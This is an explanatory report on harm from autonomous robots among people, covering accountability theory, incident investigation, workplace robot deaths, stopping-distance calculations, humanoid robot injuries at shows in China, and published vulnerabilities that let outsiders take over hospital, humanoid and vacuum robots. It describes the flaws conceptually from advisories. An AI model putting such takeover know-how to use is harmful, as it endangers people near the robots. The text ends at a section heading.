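# Security risks of autonomous robots among people, and how accountability requirements respond

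## What robots among people are, and what accountability means

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically, with software making some or all of the decisions. For decades most robots worked in factories, inside safety cages that kept people away. Robots now also carry medicines through hospitals, make deliveries along pavements, help in homes and drive passengers across cities. They can hurt people nearby because something breaks, someone misuses them, or an outsider has taken control. The injury may look the same in all three cases, so investigators need a record of what the robot sensed and did to tell them apart. Holding someone accountable also requires a body with the authority to demand an explanation.

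The subject includes driverless cars, because they also sense, decide and move among people. It excludes AI agents without a body, even those that may damage data or cause financial losses.

These machines differ from older factory robots in how much their designers could settle in advance. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) contrast automation with autonomy in the Stanford textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. In an automated welding cell, engineers design the workspace together with the machine and prepare a response to the variations they expect. An autonomous robot must work in surroundings that nobody arranged for it, so its software must choose actions that no engineer specified.

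The people around these robots also differ from those in factories. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) point out that factory operators take training courses and follow strict protocols, whereas a care robot may serve a child or a frail person with about as much preparation as a vacuum cleaner requires. They expect more accidents per robot than in industry. They base this forecast on exposure, and they found accident counts hard to obtain even for industrial robots.

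### One delivery

Dartmouth Hitchcock Medical Center, an American hospital, acquired three TUG robots from Aethon to carry medication from its pharmacy to the wards of a new building. The walk had become too long for the pharmacy's technicians, according to Dartmouth Health. Aethon maps each building itself with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, because existing drawings are typically inaccurate, the company explains in *It's more than a delivery robot*. The robot navigates by that map and its sensors, and it exchanges signals with lifts, fire alarms and automatic doors over Wi-Fi, as Paganini (2022) reported in *JekyllBot:5 flaws allow hacking TUG autonomous mobile robots in hospitals*.

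A trip by a robot of this type begins when a pharmacist loads a drawer and selects a ward. Software turns measurements from the robot's lidar, cameras and wheel sensors into the shapes of nearby objects, such as a wall, a doorway or a parked trolley. Another program estimates the robot's position by comparing these shapes with a stored map and combining the result with earlier measurements. A planner then picks a route to the ward and a short path around the trolley. A controller converts the path into wheel speeds, measures how the wheels respond and corrects any error. The movement changes what the sensors detect, and the cycle, which Gammelli and colleagues call See-Think-Act, repeats.

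Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, a survey of AI in physical machines, that an error early in this chain alters the inputs to every later step. If the position estimate is off by a metre, the planner can make no mistakes of its own and still send the robot across the wrong part of the floor.

The steps also run concurrently and at different rates. On a drone, in an example from Gammelli and colleagues, object detection may run about 30 times a second, the path planner 10 times and the flight controller 200 times, while the three-dimensional map updates only twice. The planner may therefore be using a map that is half a second old. Anyone reconstructing an accident needs accurate time stamps to determine which version of the map the planner had when it chose the path.

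Many robots use ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, to carry data between these programs. Despite its name, ROS 2 is open-source middleware, which is software that passes messages between other programs. Each program is a *node*. A node publishes messages on a *topic*, a named channel for one kind of data, such as laser scans or speed commands, and any node that needs the data subscribes to that topic. The ROS 2 documentation's *Basic Concepts* calls this exchange "anonymous", meaning that a publisher need not know which nodes receive its messages.

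This arrangement makes recording easy, because an event recorder, the robot's counterpart to an aircraft's flight data recorder, can subscribe to the relevant topics without changes to the programs that publish on them. It also creates a security risk. If a motor node acts on any message on the speed-command topic, an outsider can turn the robot's wheels by publishing there, unless the designers have restricted who may publish.

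The original Robot Operating System (ROS) came out of a Stanford project in 2007 and spread through research laboratories. Its developers redesigned it from the ground up as ROS 2 because it lacked many features that commercial robots need (Macenski, Foote and colleagues, 2022, *Robot Operating System 2*). Gammelli and colleagues list real-time communication and better security among the improvements. Hospital robots already use ROS 2. Carnegie Mellon University's *System Summary* describes a delivery and restocking robot for operating rooms that runs it.

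Few of these robots work entirely on their own. Staff at Aethon's command centre watch customers' robots around the clock and step in when necessary. Fraunhofer IML's *A Game-Changer for Hospital Logistics* describes a transport robot with a remote link. The research institute piloted it at a hospital in Münster, Germany, in 2023 because the corridors were chaotic, partly public and full of untrained people. A remote operator is someone who can watch or direct a robot from elsewhere. "Operator" alone means the person or organisation that runs the robot where people are, in this case the hospital.

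A fleet may also have a cloud account, which staff log in to online to assign jobs or check on the robots. Researchers at the University of Waterloo are developing hospital robots that rely on cloud software to coordinate them. Makers can also change a robot remotely, and Aethon loads software updates automatically. The command behind a robot's movement may therefore come from its own planner, a remote operator, a recent update or anyone who has the account password.

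### Safety and security

Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm to people, whatever the cause. Security is the protection of a system against people who try to misuse, alter or control it. A robot with a worn brake is unsafe even if no intruder can reach it. Leaking camera pictures is a security failure, even if the robot never touches anyone. A takeover, in which an unauthorised person gains control of some or all of a robot's functions, is a security failure that can also make the robot unsafe.

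The TUG robots are an example. In April 2022 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory, *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, about the server that controls the robots. The US health department passed the warning on to hospitals in its *ICS Advisory* (2022). The server did not check who was connecting to its websocket, a connection that stays open for traffic in both directions, so anyone who could reach the server over the network could take control of the robots without a password. CISA rated this flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity. A separate missing check let anyone with the same network access create new administrator accounts.

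This can be dangerous even when every part of the robot works. The intruder's instructions reach the robot through the server that normally directs it, so a heavy machine moves where the intruder wants. The Cyber Post quoted Cynerio, the security firm that found the flaws, as warning that an attacker could crash the robots into people or objects.

The case documents a way the robot could cause harm, but no actual injury. Version 24 of Aethon's software fixed the vulnerabilities, the company checked that its customers' firewalls were active, and CISA knew of no public exploits. The advisory does not address whether the robot's own obstacle sensors would have stopped it before it reached a person.

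Suppose a delivery robot hits a visitor at a corridor corner and breaks her wrist. The cause could be a faulty lidar, an outdated map, a remote operator's mistake or an attacker who took control of the robot, and a witness could not tell which. An investigator who checks only the brakes and sensors would miss an attack.

### Who answers, and to whom

The visitor will want to know what caused her injury, and she will also want someone to answer for it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European public institutions, but his analysis extends well to robots because it requires only two parties and an obligation between them.

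*Who answers* is harder to settle for a robot than for a ministry. Bovens describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to what an organisation does that outsiders cannot tell who did what. Courts and regulators often avoid this problem by holding the organisation itself to account. With the delivery robot, they would still have to decide which organisation to hold to account, because the hospital, the maker, the firm that runs the remote link and the supplier of the cloud service may be four different organisations.

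A court, a safety regulator, the hospital's board and the visitor's family could all demand an account, and each would want different information and judge it by different standards. Bovens calls this the "problem of many eyes".

The *for what* part of accountability concerns people's conduct, such as a maker shipping a server without a login check or a hospital putting off an update. The robot's swerve is the event that needs explaining, but the people are judged for what they did or failed to do.

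Bovens pays little attention to the question of *on what evidence*, because his officials can testify and produce files. Cranefield and Oren (2026) address it for machines in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, arguing that an agent which may have to account for a task must keep a trace of it: the relevant state of the world at each decision point, the options it considered, the one it took and why, and the observed results. They concede that there may be no provably correct answer to how much detail is enough.

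The *consequences* of being held to account vary widely. Bovens distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information by the possibility of consequences, but he allows that these can be informal, such as bad publicity, and that a body other than the forum may impose them. Cranefield and Oren, drawing on research into public services, list correcting the failure, punishing those responsible, compensating those harmed and guaranteeing that the failure will not recur.

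The robot itself might be the actor. Cranefield and Oren think software agents should learn to take part in accountability, and they illustrate the idea with a fictional earthquake. A supply robot arrives hours late because it met an obstacle missing from its map. The human operator asks why it did not request a new aerial survey. Its rules allowed a request only if the map was at least a day old, and this one was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour and postpones maintenance on the mapping drones so that they can fly more often. Several drones then fail, and the operator's supervisor finds that the operator never consulted a technician.

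The robots in this story give useful accounts and receive better rules, but they face no consequences. Instead, the judgement of the person who postponed the maintenance comes into question. When a robot injures someone, a person or an organisation still has to be the accountable actor, and the robot contributes evidence.

*Transparency* is one of three related words that people often use as if they meant accountability. It means making information available. A maker could publish every log its robots produce and still be unaccountable because, as Bovens notes, transparency does not necessarily involve scrutiny by a specific forum.

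An *explanation* makes behaviour understandable, but it can be fluent and wrong. In *Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Agents*, Fernández-Becerra, González-Sanatamarta and colleagues (2024) criticise researchers for often developing explanation tools separately from accountability mechanisms, so that the explanations do not rest on verifiable data. They instead combine a tamper-resistant log with a language model that answers questions about it. They call what the log provides "accountability", but on Bovens's definition the log is only evidence, and accountability begins when a forum can demand the log and act on it.

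*Liability* is legal exposure to consequences such as damages, and the law attaches it to particular duties of makers and operators. It overlaps with accountability, since a court is one kind of forum, but either can exist without the other. In an example from Cranefield and Oren, a contractor who followed every safety regulation is not liable for an accident, but a tribunal may recommend new procedures. A company can also pay a settlement without explaining what happened.

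### Three questions after an incident

A forum can judge only the parts of an incident that someone has reconstructed. In this work, called post-incident analysis, investigators try to answer three questions: what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. Winfield and colleagues take these questions from established practice in fields such as aviation and health care.

Investigators in those fields aim to learn, and they usually keep their work separate from any inquiry into blame. In aviation, the information they collect after a major accident may be used only to improve safety, not to punish or sue anyone. This separation encourages staff to speak openly, but it conflicts with accountability in Bovens's sense, which requires the possibility of consequences. A robot's log will be relevant to both kinds of inquiry, and a technician who expects it to be used in court has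 a reason to tell the investigator less.

A staged accident shows how the three questions depend on the record. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) had volunteers act out a day in a warehouse where "Paul" lifts boxes in a powered suit. He scuffles with his supervisor, "Mike", who falls. Later, working alone against advice, Paul collapses under a box. The suit sent data to an ethical black box, a type of event recorder. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) had drafted an open standard for these recorders in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. Two other volunteers, who had not seen the events, then investigated.

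Establishing **what happened** requires position, speed, forces, commands and sensor readings, all recorded on a common clock. The suit's recorder was designed to store twelve values once a second. That was enough to explain Paul's collapse, because every value dropped to zero when he fell, and the investigators could conclude with high confidence that the suit had lost power. One sample per second would be far too coarse for a fast event, since a drone's flight controller, at the rate given earlier, issues about 200 corrections in that time.

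Explaining **why it happened** requires the robot's internal state and the origin of each command. The record of the scuffle contained no arm movements by the suit, which suggested that Paul had not pushed Mike. But a fault that day had kept the muscle-sensor readings out of the recorder, and without them the investigators had little confidence in that conclusion. For the delivery robot, investigators would need its estimated position, the path it chose, the software version it was running and the account that sent the last instruction. Without the account, they may be unable to tell a takeover from a planning error. Some causes will not be in the machine's data. The investigators learned from interviews that Paul had ignored his manager and had not waited for a replacement supervisor.

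To work out **how to prevent it**, investigators need evidence from other machines and other days. The volunteers recommended a fail-safe so that a power cut could not freeze the suit under load, an alarm for failed muscle sensors, and rules on distance and supervision. To decide whether such a change is worth making across a fleet, an operator needs to know how often the same fault has occurred without hurting anyone. Many of the routine investigations at airlines and hospitals concern minor incidents and near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. A recorder that saves data only when the robot hits something will not capture near misses.

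## How robots injure people without an attacker

On 29 March 2018, a 63-year-old worker entered a robot cell to adjust a sensor, then asked the operator to restart the equipment. The worker watched three robots complete two cycles without incident, and stepped into one robot's pod during the third. The robot moved down, struck the worker's head and pushed it onto a jig, a frame that holds parts in place, where a probe pierced the skull. The Machine Record, a public register, published this account as *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* and credits it to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator.

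Nothing in the narrative suggests that a part was broken. The robot apparently repeated a movement it had already made twice, this time with the worker underneath. The narrative doesn't explain why the worker stepped into the pod, or mention a gate switch or light curtain (a beam that stops a machine when someone crosses it) that should have stopped the robot.

### People inside the robot's space

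Anyone who enters a factory robot's cage is supposed to shut off the power first and lock the switch so that nobody can turn it back on. A worker who skips the lock can be injured if someone else restarts the robot.

Several earlier deaths happened this way, all involving robots that still had power. *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) collects these cases from official investigations. In one, a moulding machine started a cycle while a worker stood on top of its robot looking for tools. In another, a laser-guided forklift restarted while a worker was removing debris from it. In a third, someone accidentally tripped a light sensor and a robotic platform hit the worker.

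After a death in 1984, federal investigators concluded that the safety rail around the robot was probably better at stopping people from entering by accident than on purpose. The workers did not seem to have realised that the back of the moving robot could crush someone against a fixed pole. The CDC, the US public health agency, described the 1984 death as the country's first documented robot death. Layne dates the first to 1979, when a robot arm hit a worker at a car plant and kept retrieving parts for half an hour before anyone found the body.

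A hospital delivery robot has no cage, and visitors will not lock off its power before walking past. People enter its space all day, so the robot itself has to detect them and stop.

### What 41 deaths can and cannot establish

Layne, a researcher at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), studied how often robots kill people at work. He used the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, a federal database that draws on death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and government files. The database had no separate code for robots, so he searched its written descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton", then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved.

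His definition was broad. A death would count if a robot arm knocked someone into a second machine that killed them, or if someone fell from a height while repairing a robot. It would not count if the description mentioned robots only as part of the victim's usual job.

The search found 41 deaths over 26 years. In 32 of them a robot moving under its own power hit the person directly, and at least 24 happened during maintenance. When the description specified the maintenance task, it was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Thirty-four of the robots were stationary and seven were mobile.

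The number of deaths in the United States barely changed from one five-year period to the next, although annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000 between 1993 and 2017. This doesn't show that each robot became safer, because the installation figures are global and nobody recorded how many hours people spent near the machines. Layne partly explains the steady count by noting that car makers, who account for many of the deaths, had adopted robots decades earlier.

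He also thinks he may have missed cases whose descriptions used none of his search keywords. EHS Today, a trade magazine, reported an earlier NIOSH count of at least 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, about 50% more than his count over a shorter period. The two counts may have used different definitions of a robot, and neither is reliable enough to treat as exact.

Trends within the 41 cases are even less reliable. Descriptions mentioned maintenance in 42 per cent of the deaths before 2005 and 73 per cent afterwards, but the later descriptions were also longer and more detailed. Maintenance may have become more dangerous, or clerks may only have recorded it more often.

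The study is good evidence that people who reach into live machines are at risk. It is of little use for judging the risk to a patient in a corridor, because the census covers only deaths at work and most of the robots were traditional industrial ones. For injuries, CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* notes that worker data systems lack details on how robot incidents happened, and NIOSH relies on individual investigations to supply them.

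### How much distance a robot needs

Where there is no cage, a robot can protect people by measuring how far away they are and stopping before they meet. The distance it needs depends on how far both of them move before it comes to rest. Engineers add up four quantities:

*S* = *v*ₕ × (*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ × *t*ᵣ + *b* + *m*

Here *S* is the minimum separation when the sensors detect the person. The person approaches at speed *v*ₕ throughout the robot's reaction time *t*ᵣ and stopping time *t*ₛ. The robot continues at speed *v*ᵣ while it reacts, then travels a braking distance *b*. The margin *m* allows for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot, and for a hand or arm that reaches ahead of the body.

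Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop, with a braking distance of 0.15 metres. The margins total 0.2 metres.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Robot's travel while reacting | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Robot's braking distance | given | 0.15 |
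| Margins | given | 0.20 |
| **Minimum separation** | | **1.09** |

The robot must therefore start reacting when the person is about 1.1 metres away. The person's movement accounts for more than half of that distance, so slowing the robot shortens it only slightly. At half a metre per second, with the same stopping time and half the braking distance, the robot would still need almost a metre.

If the software takes 0.5 seconds to react instead of 0.1, the person covers 1.28 metres, the robot travels half a metre before it begins to brake, and the total distance needed rises to about 2.1 metres. A child running at 3 metres per second would need 1.65 metres even with the faster reaction.

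These values are illustrative. A real installation should use the terms and margins required by the current edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots.

The robot's speed in the formula must also be the speed of whichever part is moving towards the person. A humanoid standing in place has a walking speed of zero, but a foot swinging at 5 metres per second would travel half a metre during a reaction time of 0.1 seconds. The distance must be measured from the furthest point the leg can reach.

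A minimum separation can also help investigators. Du and Chen (2026) propose *Audita*, an audit system for groups of robots, and give a breach of the separation threshold as an example of an event that should trigger an investigation. This trigger would detect near misses as well as collisions, if the robot measured the distance correctly.

### When the robot does not detect someone

The calculation starts when the robot detects a person. If a trolley hides a child until she is half a metre away, the robot in the example cannot stop in time, however well its brakes work. Sensors may also point the wrong way or return too weak a signal, and software may mistake a person for part of the background. Layne lists poor weather, low light, extreme temperatures and objects of the same colour among the conditions that sensors still need to handle better.

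In March 2026 a humanoid robot dancing in a shopping mall in Shaanxi, China, hit a child in the face with its arm. According to OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), the robot did not detect the child and continued its routine. This entry in the OECD's incident monitor is an AI-generated summary of news coverage, so it is weak evidence of the cause. It also leaves unclear whether the robot was using any system to detect people. Better sensors or software would help if a detector missed the child, but a robot that replays a fixed dance without a detector needs a barrier. Improving its vision would not help unless the dance program used the result.

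An incident in Chengdu a month earlier may have had a different cause. A robot about 1.6 metres tall left its planned path during a show in a mall, moved towards the crowd and knocked over an elderly spectator, who suffered soft-tissue bruising. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026), another AI-generated summary, calls the incident a malfunction. A bad position estimate, a slipping foot or a wrong command could have sent the robot off its path.

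Regulators have asked for protection that still works when the main software makes a mistake. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop in Manchester with six British regulatory and assurance bodies. The evidence they listed for a safety case included testing to demonstrate that the AI and the safety system are independent of each other. A robot with a separate sensor and stop circuit, for instance, could still halt after its main vision program had missed someone.

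### When a remote operator makes a mistake

Many robots that perform in public do not choose their own movements. A nearby operator starts a routine by remote control and decides whether the audience is far enough away. The audience's safety therefore depends on the operator, who often has little training.

*5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), a report in the magazine 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek), reports that entering the business has become cheap. One leading maker cut the price of a humanoid to 99,000 yuan in 2025, and some new models cost less than 10,000 yuan. An amusement-park manager, quoted under the pseudonym Huang Nan, said that someone with no experience could easily learn to work the remote control. At his own park, a safety attendant accompanies each performance, and staff clear the crowd before any large movement.

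A museum in Xiangyang took no such precautions when a kindergarten class visited on 12 November 2025. 聯合新聞網's *看機器人表演竟被一腳踢掉4顆牙！5歲女童吃流質食物逾半年* describes surveillance footage of children standing around a humanoid robot. The robot moved forward under a staff member's control, lifted a leg and spun, and its foot hit a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. The museum said that the robot was still in training and rehearsal and that this was not a scheduled public show.

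The remote operator was a full-time employee of Hefei Anda Exhibition Technology, posted to the museum. A museum official said the operator "did not properly judge the safe distance", according to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her at Hubei Science Museum*. This is the clearest account of operator error among the recent public incidents, but the museum has an interest in where the blame falls. The girl's family repeatedly asked for the employee's qualifications and training records and received none, 中国新闻周刊 reported. Anda later confirmed a settlement but would not disclose its terms, according to 三立新聞網's *5歲女童遭機器人「爆頭迴旋踢」！噴血慘斷4顆牙 官方證實：宇樹機器人*.

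Seven months after the accident in Xiangyang, a robot kicked another child during a martial-arts show at a botanical garden's amusement park in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. On 1 June 2026, Children's Day in China, the humanoid spun into a flying kick and struck the boy in the abdomen. He doubled over in pain, though his mother later said he was all right. The show had no cordon and nobody keeping order, according to 自由時報's *中國兒童節驚魂！機器人武術表演「飛踢」 男童蜷縮倒地畫面曝光* (2026). TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) also reported that the boy had no serious injuries and that his parents had gone to the police.

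*有片｜新疆男童遭機械人踢中捂腹蹲地 網民：家長及景區皆有責任*, by 林, cites a report in the Chinese newspaper Dahe Daily in which the boy's parent said that the person in charge of the park was controlling the robot. If so, that person may have triggered the kick without noticing the boy, or may have started a longer routine that included it. The robot may also have turned further than usual. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* lists the exact cause of the kick as not established and identifies the robot as probably a G1, a small humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree.

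The park responded by posting a video of the robot wearing a note that read "I was wrong" and blamed its martial-arts master, a legendary Taoist. The post also advertised further shows. In Bovens's terms this was publicity rather than an account, because nobody explained who had pressed which control or why children were standing within the robot's reach.

A person can also control a robot remotely by having it copy their movements. In December 2025 a Unitree G1 that was imitating someone's movements kicked an engineer during a test, according to OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025). A step or kick that is harmless where the person is standing may hit someone where the robot is. Investigators would need a record of both the person's movements and the robot's to see whether the robot had copied them faithfully.

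### Harm without contact

A woman in Macau was treated in hospital in 2026 after a humanoid robot startled her without touching her. She was looking at her phone on an evening walk when she noticed the robot behind her. She shouted at it that it was making her heart race and felt unwell, but she had no injuries and did not press charges. Police told the AFP news agency that a Macanese man in his fifties was operating the robot. He said he was testing it and meant to use it to promote his business, according to CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot*.

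The Macau Post reported that the robot belonged to an education centre, whose head went with the woman to the hospital. The published accounts do not establish whether the man steered the robot up behind her or it was following a route or a person by itself. They also do not establish how close it came.

The separation formula would not have prevented this incident, because it protects people from being hit, and the robot frightened the woman without hitting her. Preventing that kind of harm requires making sure people know a robot is coming, for example by having it approach from the front or make a sound.

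### Falls and emergency stops

A humanoid robot usually falls when its motors lose power, unlike a robot on four wheels, because its software keeps it balanced by adjusting its joints many times a second. A slip, a push, a weak battery or a software fault can make it fall.

A rough calculation shows the energy involved. Commentators put the G1's weight at roughly 35 kilograms, according to Particle.news' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Child During Public Demo in Xinjiang*, an aggregator rather than the maker. Assume that the robot is 1.3 metres tall and topples like a stiff, uniform rod. Its centre of mass begins 0.65 metres up, so by the time it is flat on the floor it has released

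*E* = *m* × *g* × *h* = 35 × 9.8 × 0.65 ≈ 220 joules.

The same robot walking at 1 metre per second has only about 18 joules of kinetic energy. In this model, the top of the falling robot's head reaches the floor at roughly 6 metres per second. A real fall will differ because the knees bend and the robot may put out its arms. The injury also depends on which part of the robot lands on a person and who that person is.

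A toppling robot can hit a person harder if they stand slightly further away. It would lean against an adult 20 centimetres away before gaining much speed, although it might still knock that person over. If the nearest person is a child a metre away, the fall has released about 80 joules by the time the robot's head reaches her, at roughly chest height. She is out of reach of a simple topple only if she stands further away than the robot's full height.

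These numbers make the emergency stop difficult to design. On many machines, pressing it cuts power to the motors, which is the right response when the danger is a moving arm. But cutting power to a standing humanoid can make it fall, and almost certainly will if the robot is halfway through a spinning kick with one foot on the ground.

The separation rule does not solve this problem. In the worked example, the robot stops with only the 0.2-metre margin between it and the person. If its motors then go slack, it collapses with the person well within the distance it can fall.

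The robot could avoid the fall by keeping its power on while it lowers itself into a stable crouch, but this takes time. If the crouch lasts a full second, a person walking towards the robot covers 1.76 metres during the reaction and the stop, compared with 0.64 metres in the original example. Crouching also requires working software and motors, which may be what has failed. A sensible design might have the robot try to crouch first, and cut the power only if it fails to follow the command. The recorder then needs its own power supply so that investigators have data from the seconds after the button is pressed, when the injury may occur.

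### What safety standards leave open

Standards for industrial robots give makers of legged robots a starting point for considering stopping times, guarding and distance from people. But a calculation that ends when the robot stops moving leaves out the risk that it then topples, and a cage is little use around a robot meant to move through a crowd.

Research on robots' physical safety is ahead of safety standards. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most dealt with physical safety, including collision avoidance, joints that yield on contact, and control methods that cope with hardware failures and falls. Fewer addressed standards or cybersecurity, and Sárosi found that key safety standards were being adapted too slowly to keep up with the technology. A laboratory may therefore know how to make a robot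 fall more gently before buyers have an agreed way to test whether it does.

The problem extends beyond legged robots. At the Manchester workshop, participants discussing robots that inspect railways said that the lack of established standards or benchmarks complicated regulatory approval. They also wanted safety cases to account for trespassers, whom human-operated systems can often handle better. A child invited to a robot performance presents the same difficulty if she wanders up to the robot.

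Huang said that public robot shows in China have no common standard, and that remote operators do not know how much protection is enough to comply. The industry has not yet agreed on how far away children should stand. The usual measures are a stage or cordon, an attendant, and age and height limits for participants, all of which depend on the organisers' own discipline. Experts quoted in the same magazine report proposed safety assessments before robots enter malls, parks and schools, mandatory accident reporting, and common training for operators.

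## How outsiders take control of robots

The museum employee in Xiangyang was authorized to use the remote control. An outsider who takes over a robot could cause the same injury from the next room or another country, even if every motor and sensor works as designed.

A robot's legitimate users set up its Wi-Fi connection, manage it through an online account and steer it from an app, while its own programs exchange messages with each other. Each of these routes needs *authentication*, which establishes who is sending a command, and *authorisation*, which establishes whether that sender may give this command to this robot. Most of the takeovers described here were possible because the maker had left out one of these checks.

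Nearly all the evidence comes from researchers who broke into robots to test them. Real intrusions have happened too. In 2024, strangers took control of Ecovacs robot vacuums in people's homes and shouted slurs through them. But no injury appears to have been reported from any of the flaws described below.

### Wireless setup

A new robot does not have its owner's Wi-Fi password, so the owner usually sends it from a phone over Bluetooth. The robot has little way to distinguish the owner's phone from one in the corridor outside. To address this, the maker can require a button press on the robot or a code printed inside its casing. Without such a check, anyone within radio range can begin the setup.

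On 27 August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published an account of how he took over a Unitree G1 EDU, an edition of the small G1 humanoid. The robot that kicked the boy in Urumqi was probably also a G1. Laflamme spent about three months on the work, according to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026).

The robot lacked several protections. It answered setup messages from devices that had not paired with it. Changing its settings still required a secret key, which the robot sent out in encrypted form. Only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt the key, but it did so for any logged-in Unitree account, without checking whether the account's holder owned the robot. The setup program also did not limit the length of the data it received, an old and common programming error that can let a sender run their own code. Because the program had *root* privileges, meaning unrestricted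 control of the computer, an intruder's code would have them too.

Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) explains that this computer runs the robot's movement, cameras and speakers. Laflamme said someone could use it to watch and listen to people nearby, make the robot speak, alter the software that moves it, or switch off its collision detection. Switching off collision detection would make the separation distance calculated earlier ineffective, because the robot would never begin to react.

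Laflamme also warned that one hijacked G1 could attack another within Bluetooth range. He tested this on two robots in a single room, which is not enough to show whether an attack would spread through a warehouse. That would depend on how close the robots came to each other, how long they stayed close and which software each was running.

Reports of the repair differ because they appeared at different times. Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, before the disclosure. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), published on 28 August, could not confirm that any version of the robot's own software fixed the remaining faults. By December Modern Robotics & A.I. could report that Unitree had released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the attack, although Laflamme had not checked it himself.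 The official record, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), lists versions up to 1.5.2 as vulnerable. (INCIBE is Spain's national cybersecurity agency, and a CVE number identifies a publicly disclosed flaw.)

The cloud check covered every robot at once, but the firmware update protects a robot only after someone installs it. Until then, the faults in the setup program remain. The Hacker News noted that after July an intruder needed either an account bound to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. Anyone who had collected keys before the change might still have been able to use them.

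Laflamme's disclosure was the second of its kind in a year. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre showed that the Bluetooth setup on four Unitree models, including the G1, relied on encryption keys that were built into the software and that Makris had already made public. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that the pair had contacted Unitree in May and that the company stopped replying in July. Unitree treated Laflamme better, fixing the cloud flaw within about two months of his report and paying him $6,700 in rewards, and he praised its security team.

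### Cloud accounts

A Bluetooth intruder has to be nearby. Someone who exploits a cloud service can reach robots in other people's homes from anywhere.

Shark's connected vacuums each carry a digital certificate, a file that proves the vacuum's identity to the cloud service. A researcher known as tokay0 extracted the certificate from one vacuum and found that it also let him control a second one he had bought. The service correctly identified which vacuum the certificate belonged to but did not restrict the certificate to that vacuum. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) quotes a security tester who calls this a "classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". On models with the hardware, an intruder could also access the live camera, the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

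Over 24 hours, tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one cloud region. About 674,000 of those devices responded in a way that suggested they could receive commands. These numbers indicate the flaw's possible reach. He took control of one vacuum besides his first, and there is no public evidence that criminals used the method.

SharkNinja, the maker, acknowledged his report in March 2026 but had not fixed the flaw when he went public on 13 July, according to CyberInsider (2026). He recorded it as fixed on 20 July, and the company told Vacuum Wars (2026) that it had "completely addressed" the problem. The fix was made in the cloud and owners had nothing to install, so slow updating by customers is unlikely to explain the four-month delay.

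DJI's Romo vacuums had a similar weakness. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, extracted the digital token that proved he owned his Romo so that he could steer it with a games controller. Fortune (2026) reports that DJI's servers then gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could have watched live video, switched on microphones and drawn up floor plans of strangers' homes, but he reported the flaw instead.

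A hijacked vacuum mostly threatens privacy, since it is light and stays on the floor. The same mistake in a service that directs heavy delivery robots would put people at risk of injury, as the missing login check on Aethon's hospital server did.

### Messages inside the robot

Programs inside a robot often accept messages from each other without checking them, because designers assume nobody else can reach the internal network. That assumption fails as soon as the robot joins an office Wi-Fi network or one of its programs connects to an outside network.

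The Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, did not check who was sending messages to the program that stores custom movements, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-27509*. A person on the same network could plant code that would run with full privileges when the operator pressed a particular button. The code would survive a restart and might run after the intruder had left the building.

Laflamme's second finding in the G1 was of this kind and did not require Bluetooth. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) describes a gateway that passed outside messages to the robot's internal network without authentication, a chat feature that did not properly check uploaded files, and a fixed secret key that any program on the robot could read. Together, these flaws allowed someone on the same network to run commands as root. The chat feature ran on the same computer as the software involved in walking.

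Outsiders could also take control of robots through software updates. *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), states that outsiders could alter Unitree's update files and that robots would still accept them as genuine. As of February 2026, however, no one had publicly documented a way to get an altered update onto a robot without its owner's knowledge.

### The operator's app

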